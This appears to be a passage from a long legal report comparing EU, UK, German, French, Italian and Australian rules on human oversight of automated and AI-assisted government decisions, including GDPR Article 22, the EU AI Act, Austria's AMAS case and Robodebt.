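The EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them the next year. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the computer's results without influencing them. The Dutch government relied on the guidelines when it stressed, in an answer to the lower house of parliament, that human involvement must not be a formality.

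The officer who denied Hale's benefits in half a minute had the authority to grant them, but she could hardly have considered all the relevant data in that time. If European regulators learned how quickly she decided, they would probably treat the denial as a solely automated decision. The European guidelines do not bind courts, though. Among the US rules, OPM's hiring guidance comes closest to the regulators' view, but it does not cover benefits.

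The Dutch authority adds that the official must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The agency must be able to explain this in court if necessary. The official must also step in before the decision affects the person, so a review only after a benefit has stopped would come too late to make it a human decision.

This requires expertise, but not necessarily the expertise an agency would need to work without the tool. A tax official could understand that a system gives extra weight to late returns and still be unable to work out what someone owes. The EU guidelines require the reviewer to be competent to change the decision, which should rule her out, but neither document requires her to be able to reach a decision without first seeing the computer's answer.

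Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes separate guidance that the Dutch authority published in July 2025 to help organizations arrange meaningful human intervention. Organizations that commented on the guidance were still unsure about basic terms seven years after the GDPR took effect. According to the summary of their responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), they requested practical examples and asked what a "decision" is, when an effect is significant, and what legal status the guidance has.

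The authority then asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan to bring its use of risk scores into line with the law, and listed its expectations in a letter of August 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). It expected the tax administration to test for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterward. Being selected as a risk must have no significant effects until a person has intervened meaningfully, and must not automatically cause other significant effects. According to its accompanying note, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, an agency may select people by risk without a specific law only under such conditions.

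### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's employment service spent years in court over how much a statistical score may influence a decision. In 2016, it began developing AMAS, a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as their age, gender, education, health, care duties and previous jobs. The system sorted them into groups with high, medium and low chances. The service planned to give the middle group the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The low group could use most programs but not expensive specialist training. Advisers would make the final decision.

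The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before all advisers were due to start using it. The authority acknowledged that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but it did not consider them binding and thought some decisions might rest on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. In its view, the guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers, and whether advisers with little time would simply copy the score was a separate question.

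The country's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment two weeks after the *SCHUFA* ruling, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the advisers' final say did not in itself rule out an automated decision, because in *SCHUFA*, too, somebody else made the final decision. Training and guidelines might show that the score was not the only basis for sorting people, but the score could still be decisive. The court saw no provision in the employment service's statute authorizing such a decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else the advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

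In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the evidence that persuaded it:

- Advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances.
- Their training covered things the system ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing.
- They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score in each individual case, and the software could not overwrite their corrections.
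- Every regional office had someone who could check a doubtful score.
- The service tracked advisers' changes, so it could intervene if someone routinely accepted the scores.

An adviser who interviews every jobseeker and forms her own view contributes much more than a signature. She needs time and some knowledge of the job market, so an agency that wanted to copy this arrangement would have to keep advisers who have both.

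The ruling is less convincing on whether the advisers used their independence. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court found no indication that advisers would let the score determine their decisions, given their instructions and the controls. But instructions show only what an employer wants its staff to do. The system had also run only as a pilot, so the court could not examine how advisers treated the score in everyday use nationwide.

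The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The employment service won, but the ban had forced it to delete everything it had developed, and it lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive AMAS and that one would probably use AI for the task today.

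Article 22 slowed automation in Austria, mostly because a regulator could ban the whole system before any jobseeker sued. In the United States, the students and the humanities grantees had to go to court after the government had acted. But Austria's parliament could probably have ended the dispute over Article 22 by passing a law that authorized the score and included suitable safeguards. The employment service would then have had less reason to show that its advisers used their own judgment.

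### The right to an explanation

If a decision falls under Article 22, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet would not explain the result in detail, citing trade secrets.

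The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might help. The agency could tell Hale that she would have qualified if the system had left out the $240, so that she would know what to dispute.

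Trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing the request, and *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting* (2026) summarizes the judgment as ruling out blanket refusals. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. An agency that bought its software would face the same problem as Dun & Bradstreet and would need a contract that lets it obtain the information from the supplier.

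The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An agency that relies on a language model could find this difficult to provide, because the reasons the model writes may not be the ones behind its recommendation. A well-written letter that would satisfy a US court might therefore fail the CJEU's test.

An agency can avoid this duty to explain by keeping an official meaningfully involved in the decision. In December 2025, Austria's top administrative court held that people have a right to such an explanation only if an automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect was actually made, not if one was merely possible. National law may still require the agency to give reasons, as Dutch law does. But without the information the agency is withholding, the person affected may have trouble proving that the official's role was only nominal.

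### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

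The change would probably matter more to banks and employers than to agencies. The exception for decisions authorized by national law would remain, and the legislature would still have to provide safeguards. But courts might read the exceptions less narrowly if the rule were written as a list of permissions.

The amendment soon met resistance from EU governments, whose agreement it needs. In February 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where these governments negotiate, circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The European Parliament must also agree to any final text.

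Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7 on the part of the package that amends the AI Act, but by June the data protection part had fallen behind, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Austrian data protection authority had expected talks on the package to last two to three years, according to Schmidl's *Digitales Omnibus-Paket der Europäischen Kommission* (2025). As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 appears to still be in force.

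### Britain's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

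British statute now includes a test of meaningful human involvement that EU regulators had set out only in guidelines. A person who merely signs should not count as meaningful involvement, but the consequences for the agency are milder than under EU law, because British agencies may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone without a specific law authorizing it. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Limits remain tighter for sensitive data, so an agency has less freedom to automate a disability claim that depends on medical records than a claim that depends only on income.

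A British benefits office would still need the legal power to let software deny claims like Hale's. If it had that power, data protection law would not require an officer to look at her pay slips before the denial. Hale would have to ask for a person to review it afterward, and the office could manage with fewer officers if most people in her position did not ask.

The Act also lets the government specify in regulations, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The regulations could require that a reviewer have enough time to read the file or be able to decide the case without the software, or they could accept a quick check by someone with neither the time nor the ability.

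## What does the EU AI Act's human oversight article add for public authorities?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI that agencies use for sensitive purposes, such as judging benefits claims. This requirement applies even when an official makes the final decision, so it covers many tools that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For most of these tools, however, a person must be able to step in but doesn't have to consider each case. Agencies have until at least December 2027 to comply, because the EU postponed these duties in July 2026.

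### Which government work is high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Agencies are more likely to use the ones in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. It includes AI that agencies use to:

- decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, in the words of Statewatch's *Annex I*
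- assess whether someone may commit a crime or become a victim of one, or how reliable a piece of evidence is
- assess the risk posed by people who want to enter a country, or help examine asylum, visa and residence applications
- help judges research and apply the law
- identify people at a distance, for example by their faces
- rank emergency calls by urgency

The list also covers school admissions, hiring and some critical infrastructure. Uses not on the list do not count as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Writing regulations is not on the list, so a European transport ministry could use AI to draft a rule on train brakes without any duty under Article 14.

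Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also omits much other expert work. Its entry on benefits covers only "natural persons", and the European Commission gives a system that assesses companies' reimbursement claims as an example of what falls outside it. The annex has no entry for taxes, and the Act's preamble says that AI used in the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities does not count as law enforcement. A system that calculates tax bills is therefore probably not high-risk, although a wrong bill can harm someone as much as a lost benefit. The preamble to the 2026 amendment warns that biased tools for assessing permit and license applications can restrict people's rights, but it lists them as an example of AI that is not high-risk.

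### What the supplier must build

The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops or supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both. Article 14 applies mainly to providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to implement, or do both. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

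The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override its output
- stop it safely

Suppose a company sells a city a system that recommends decisions on food-benefit claims. The company would have to tell the city if the system handles irregular pay badly, and give officers a way to reject a recommendation. The company might violate the article if officers could approve a recommendation with one click but needed six clicks and a written justification to reject it. The article does not cover such details, so regulators or courts would have to decide when a design makes oversight ineffective.

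In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the clause on automation bias, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address the causes of the bias, which include the setting in which people use a system. They also doubt that a duty to make people aware of the bias would be easy to enforce, and suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI.

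Defenders of the Act can fairly answer the charge that it expects too much of one person, because it does not depend on overseers alone. Providers must also meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 treats oversight as especially relevant to the risks that remain. The privacy professionals' association IAPP likewise describes oversight as no catchall in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. But these safeguards do not help an officer with forty more files to review, who may know all about automation bias and still approve a denial after half a minute.

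### What the agency must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties as deployer. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help officials do so.

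Public authorities have extra duties. They may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU's database. Before first use, they must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and describe how they will oversee it.

An officer who needed her manager's permission for every override would probably lack the necessary authority. "Support" is vaguer and could include enough time to read the file, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. The article also lets the agency decide how to organize its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Because the provider specifies those measures, it has considerable influence over how officials supervise its product.

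### Does anyone have to decide?

Article 14 requires that people can override the system "in any particular situation", but it does not generally require them to review each case. Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide 100,000 claims a year while three employees watch the error rates, open a sample of files and can stop the system. The office could argue that these employees are effectively overseeing the system.

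A regulator could disagree, and the article's wording leaves room for both views. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and must aim to protect fundamental rights, but the three employees could not tell from a chart of error rates that a particular family had lost its income by mistake. On the regulator's reading, the office might need someone to check each denial before it takes effect.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so the office would usually still need a national law that authorizes the automation. If such a law exists, the AI Act may add only the requirement for the three employees. If an official decides each claim with the system's help, the Act adds requirements for her training and authority that Article 22 of the GDPR does not state explicitly.

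Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance. An agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article does not require agencies to check each result from a system that recommends ending someone's benefits.

This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are the fields in which agencies have the most obvious uses for such systems. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Such a log would not show whether the two officers compared a pair of photographs carefully or only glanced at them before clicking "confirm".

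Article 26 also bars police who use such a system on recorded footage from relying solely on its output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. This limit still applies when the police are exempt from the two-person check.

### Competence in AI or in the subject?

Article 26 requires overseers to have "necessary competence" but doesn't specify the subject. Most of the abilities in Article 14 concern the system, such as knowing its limits and reading its output. The Act's preamble also emphasizes "an adequate level of AI literacy" for overseers. An agency could conclude that a short course from the supplier is enough.

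An overseer who understands only the AI system has a weak basis for overriding its results. Suppose a system recommends denying a disability benefit because the medical reports show no lasting damage to the applicant's spine. The overseer may know that the system is right in 94% of cases, but she cannot tell from this whether the applicant is among the other 6%. To find out, she would need to understand the reports and the legal definition of disability. The Act is therefore better read as requiring overseers of individual decisions to know the subject well enough to question a result. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the text does not mention medicine, tax law or any other field.

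The Act also has a rule on AI literacy that covers systems outside the high-risk category, such as a model that drafts regulations. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to promote AI literacy. The final amendment kept a weaker duty on agencies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

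### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system can have a use listed in Annex III and still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by making a finished text clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
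- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a file before an official assesses it.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database, but it does not need a regulator's approval first.

In its draft guidelines, the Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. A provider cannot obtain it simply by adding a person to the process, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not performing a preparatory task, regardless of who makes the decision. OPM's hiring guidance is more lenient, because an official's independent review can keep a tool out of the high-impact category.

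The Commission's draft examples for benefits offices show where it would draw the line.

| What the AI system does | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends to a caseworker whether to grant unemployment benefits | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags applications for a caseworker to investigate for fraud | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a benefit |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
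| Supplies general references to relevant laws and guidelines | Probably exempt | It does not evaluate the case |
| Summarizes medical reports | Exempt | The caseworker must still review the relevant information in the reports |
| Turns an interview into text and summarizes it | Exempt | The caseworker was present and can check the summary |
| Decides which office or caseworker receives an application | Outside Annex III | It does not evaluate eligibility |

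The exemption for summaries gives providers and agencies the most room to avoid high-risk classification. If Ruth Hale had applied for benefits in an EU country, a system that recommended denying her claim would have been high-risk. But the provider could describe its product as a tool that summarizes pay slips for an officer who must also read the originals. The summary would state that Hale earned $1,880 in the past month, omit the unusual week, and make no recommendation. An officer who knew the $1,700 limit and read only the summary would still deny the claim.

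In theory, the Commission avoids the problem of the minister's summary in *Tickner* by assuming that the caseworker will check the original documents. But the provider classifies the system before it goes on the market, based on what the provider intends it to do, and may never learn that busy caseworkers have stopped opening the pay slips.

An agency that exploited this exemption would take some risk. If it changes the purpose of an exempt system so that the system becomes high-risk, the Act treats the agency as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A regulator could argue that an office does this when it bases decisions on the summaries alone. The office could answer that it is using the tool for its stated purpose, but that its officers are using it badly.

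The draft is also meant to keep agencies and suppliers from dividing one system into several harmless parts. If one tool summarizes the pay slips, another finds the income limit and a third drafts the denial, regulators should assess them together if their combined output materially influences the decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together. This would cover an office that automated Hale's whole case in small steps, but an office that bought only the summarizer could still claim the exemption.

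Regulators and the public need to be able to find exempt systems to question them. The Commission proposed ending the requirement to register these systems, but civil society groups and the EU's data protection regulators opposed the change. In 2026 the EU kept the requirement but reduced the details that providers must enter. A provider must still name the exemption condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarize why the system meets it. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

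### Explanations

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and other EU or national laws can create exceptions. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

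Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, this one applies whether or not the decision was solely automated. It would also cover someone whose caseworker seriously considered an AI recommendation and then followed it, so the agency could not refuse to explain the system's role just because a human made the decision.

A language model could write the explanation, but the agency would still have to commit to an account of how it used the system. If the agency told Hale that an officer had independently checked her pay slips, and the logs showed that nobody had opened them, she would have good evidence for an appeal. But if the system is exempt under Article 6(3), she has no right under Article 86 to be told that an AI summary shaped the decision.

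### Who enforces the Act against agencies

National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. For AI systems used in policing, migration and the courts, the regulator must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

The 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An agency that buys such a system would usually remain under its national regulator, even though the AI Office supervises the supplier. If the agency's officers approved everything the system recommended, the two regulators might have to work out whether the system's design or the agency was at fault.

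Companies that break the oversight rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent regulators may fine its own public authorities, so an agency that breaks the rules might pay nothing. Regulators can still investigate and order the agency to fix the problem or stop using the system. The Austrian employment service's experience shows that an order to stop can harm an agency more than a fine.

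Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but an agency's decision does not become void under the Act just because nobody properly supervised the AI. Someone who lost a benefit would generally have to challenge the decision under national administrative law or the GDPR, and could use the breach as evidence.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about an AI system if they need them for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, requests under the AI Act go to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the agency or supplier if necessary. These bodies can still ask an agency directly if another law gives them that power.

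### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them nine days before that date, when it published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in its Official Journal. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Parliamentary Research Service also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

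The delay covers the classification rules and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in another part of the Act and formally began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them do not yet apply, so people probably can't use it before December 2027.

Systems already on the market or in use by December 2, 2027, generally don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" in an interview for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He warned that it encourages companies to release risky systems before the deadline.

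For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. Until then, the exception can also cover new customers. If a supplier sells a benefits tool to one city in November 2027, another city could install the same unchanged model in 2029 without having to meet the requirements until August 2030. An agency might also argue that an ordinary commercial hiring tool was never "intended" for public authorities, so it can stay exempt for longer. Some AI components of the EU's large border, migration and justice databases have until December 31, 2030 to comply.

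### The missing standard and guidelines

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one that covers human oversight. Once the EU lists such a standard in the Official Journal, regulators must presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. The standard could therefore settle much of what it means to design a system that people can "effectively" oversee. As of early December 2026, no oversight standard appears to be listed.

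Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2, 2026, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission released the draft in May and accepted comments until June 23, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final version, so its views on summaries and split systems could still change.

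Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The Commission's guidelines could clarify whether a person who oversees benefits decisions must understand benefits law or only the software.

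## Which decisions do other legal systems reserve for an official?

German law generally bars agencies from fully automating a decision that leaves them a choice. British and Australian courts have traditionally expected an authorized person to make each decision, and Canada's government requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. These rules are fairly easy to loosen. A legislature can replace discretion with a formula or pass a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision, and Canadian ministers can rewrite their rule without Parliament's approval. An agency can also satisfy several of the rules by having an official approve what the computer recommends.

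### Germany's bar on automating discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to decide an individual case entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, according to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. In German law, discretion means choosing what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to make an owner tear down a shed built without a permit. A margin of judgment is the freedom to decide whether a vague legal term fits the facts, which courts grant in only a few fields, such as grading exams.

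The rule therefore reserves less for officials than it seems to. Before closing a business, an agency must often judge whether the owner is "reliable". That judgment can take experience, but it involves no margin of judgment in the legal sense, because German courts decide the question without deferring to the agency. If the law also requires the agency to close every unreliable business, section 35a does not stop the legislature from having a computer make the decision.

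Tax and welfare offices, which handle very many cases, follow separate codes with looser rules. They may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. If Ruth Hale had applied for a German benefit and mentioned her sick colleague on the form, that might have been such a reason. The office would also have had to consider important facts she provided, even if the software had no field for them. If she had not known to mention the extra shifts, the software might have denied her claim without an official handling it.

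An agency can't lift the bar in section 35a on its own, because it needs a legal provision that permits automation. Parliament can make an exception in a later law, since the section is part of an ordinary statute. State parliaments can do the same with their own procedure acts. North Rhine-Westphalia's act has the same wording, as Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW* shows.

The bar also covers only decisions made entirely by machine, so software may recommend ordering the owner to tear down the shed as long as an official approves the order. Another section of the act requires the agency to use its discretion for the purpose the law gave it, and a court can annul the order if the official did not realize she had a choice. This protects judgment, but the court will mostly look for it in the written reasons, and a language model can list the arguments for and against demolition in seconds.

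*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) describes how technology lets civil servants work much like a "process manager", concentrating on unusual cases and on tasks that need judgment and empathy. Section 35a fits that division of labor. But a person or a system has to identify the unusual cases before they can reach an official.

### France and Italy

In 2018, French senators challenged a law that let agencies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, upheld it with limits. The agency must set the rules and criteria in advance, and it must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm treated a case, in terms the person affected can understand. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. If the person appeals to the agency, the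 agency may not base its answer on the algorithm alone.

The ban on self-revising algorithms might not cover a language model, because a supplier can fix the model's parameters before an agency uses it. The duty to explain would be harder to meet, since nobody may be able to say in detail why the model recommended a denial. The French parliament probably could not remove these limits with an ordinary law, because the Council derived them from the constitution. An official's approval could be enough to avoid them, though, because they apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision.

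Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on software that had assigned teachers to schools around the country after a 2015 reform. Some had to move far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and the education ministry did not explain how the software had chosen. In April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large numbers of standard decisions but required that people and judges be able to understand the rules the software applied. That December, it added that agencies may not leave a decision to an algorithm alone. Relying largely on Article 22 of the GDPR, it required that a person be involved who could check, confirm or reject the result.

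In the December rulings, the judges saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. Italian agencies may therefore use software for decisions that section 35a bars German agencies from fully automating, as long as a person can reject the result. Italy's government has since written this principle into the 2023 public procurement code, which it adopted under powers delegated by parliament. But a person who is able to check a result may still not do so. A 2025 law limits AI to a supporting role and makes a person solely responsible for the decision. That gives the official a reason to be careful, though she could still issue a denial without reading it.

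### Ministers, officials and computers in Britain

British courts start from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A food company challenged the wartime government's takeover of its factory. An official had signed the order, and the company argued that the commissioners, who held the power, had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal answered that ministers have too many duties to perform in person, so their officials act for them. Legally, the official's decision is the minister's own, not a delegated one, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. US courts reach a similar result by presuming instead that officials may delegate to subordinates.

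This reasoning leaves open whether software can act for a minister. Like an official, a program saves the minister from deciding thousands of cases in person, and the minister can answer to Parliament for its mistakes. But the court had in mind responsible officials who were senior enough to do the work competently, and assumed they would consider the matter.

In England and Wales, it is unclear whether an agency may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform there, regards the question as open, and its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to automated decisions and suggests that a legal framework for them may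 be "the most significant current challenge in public law", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published proposals.

British courts have rarely examined automated government tools, although the charity Public Law Project had 55 of them on its register as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. New Zealand has no general law on automated government decisions and began a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

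In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions on many benefits, provided an officer is responsible for operating it. The Act does not require an officer to look at each claim.

Parliament can also require a minister to decide personally. In 2020, the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, before he led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The court found that the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had to consider the detention order personally, and a different minister had done so instead. Parliament passed an act in 2023 to reverse that ruling.

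### The letter that was not a decision

Australian judges have insisted more firmly that a decision requires a human mind, although the ruling in the best-known case favored the agency. In 2014, the tax office sent a Mr. Pintarich a letter stating that about A$839,000 would clear his tax debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said the letter was a mistake. An official had entered information into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not read it before it went out.

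In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody at the tax office had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from the interest, so the letter did not bind the office. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that automation was changing how agencies decide. He thought that letting an agency disown what looked to outsiders like a decision would undermine administrative law.

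Pintarich lost because no human had exercised judgment, even though the majority's test appears to strongly defend human judgment. The same test could hurt someone who receives an automated denial, because she might have no decision to appeal. The test also requires little thought from the official. If the official had read the letter quickly and agreed with it, the tax office would probably have been bound.

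### Treating the computer's output as the official's decision

Australia's Parliament had already avoided this problem by statute. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each result as the head's own decision. The Migration Act has a similar clause, as do many other federal statutes. These clauses give people a decision they can appeal, but they also let the agency decide a case without an official considering it. The social security clause does not exclude discretionary decisions.

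Such a clause establishes who made a decision, but the decision can still be unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefits with their annual income in tax records. It often spread that income evenly over the year, as if a student who made A$13,000 in one summer had earned A$500 every two weeks. The government demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, then conceded in court that it could not base debts on such averages alone. Before the scheme, officials had checked these mismatches by hand, and an official who asked the student for pay slips would have seen the mistake.

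An Australian royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported on Robodebt in 2023. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations and access to the algorithms for independent experts. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024, but it was still a proposal in 2025. From December 10, 2026, a separate privacy reform will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies when computers use personal information to make significant decisions or contribute substantially to them. These measures make automation easier to detect and contest, but they do not reserve any decisions for an official.

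### Aged-care assessors without an override

Another Australian program still uses assessors and officials who sign the decisions, but it does not let them override the algorithm's result. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home care the government funds for an older person. A trained assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm uses this information to assign one of eight funding levels. According to HelloCare (2025), the health department says the tool is not AI because it follows published rules.

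Assessors can't override the funding level the tool sets, even when they judge it clinically wrong, as Liao explains in Aged Care Guide. Guidance from May 2025 had said they could adjust results, but the department removed that function before the tool went live. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided to remove it before the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guidance was about a year out of date when it was published.

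Formally, an official still decides. According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power, classifies each person but must follow the method in the rules. *Carltona* and *Pintarich* would not help an applicant here because, even though the law allowed only one conclusion, an authorized person considered the case and reached it.

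People with the same needs should get the same funding regardless of who assesses them, and a fixed method helps ensure that. But a formula can also be wrong in the same way for everyone. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man who died during a ten-month wait for care, and assessors who quit because they did not want to rubber-stamp harmful results. These accounts don't show whether the tool makes more mistakes than assessors would. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed assessors for some wrong results, even though they had no power to correct them.

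The department has since made a partial change. From June 29, 2026, delegates can return an assessment so that the assessor can correct her answers, and the tool may then produce a different level. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes a prominent critic, Kathy Eagar, who calls this a workaround. The change helps if the assessor forgot to record a fall, but not if her answers are accurate and the formula gives them too little weight. In that case, it might tempt her to change true answers to get the level she thinks is right.

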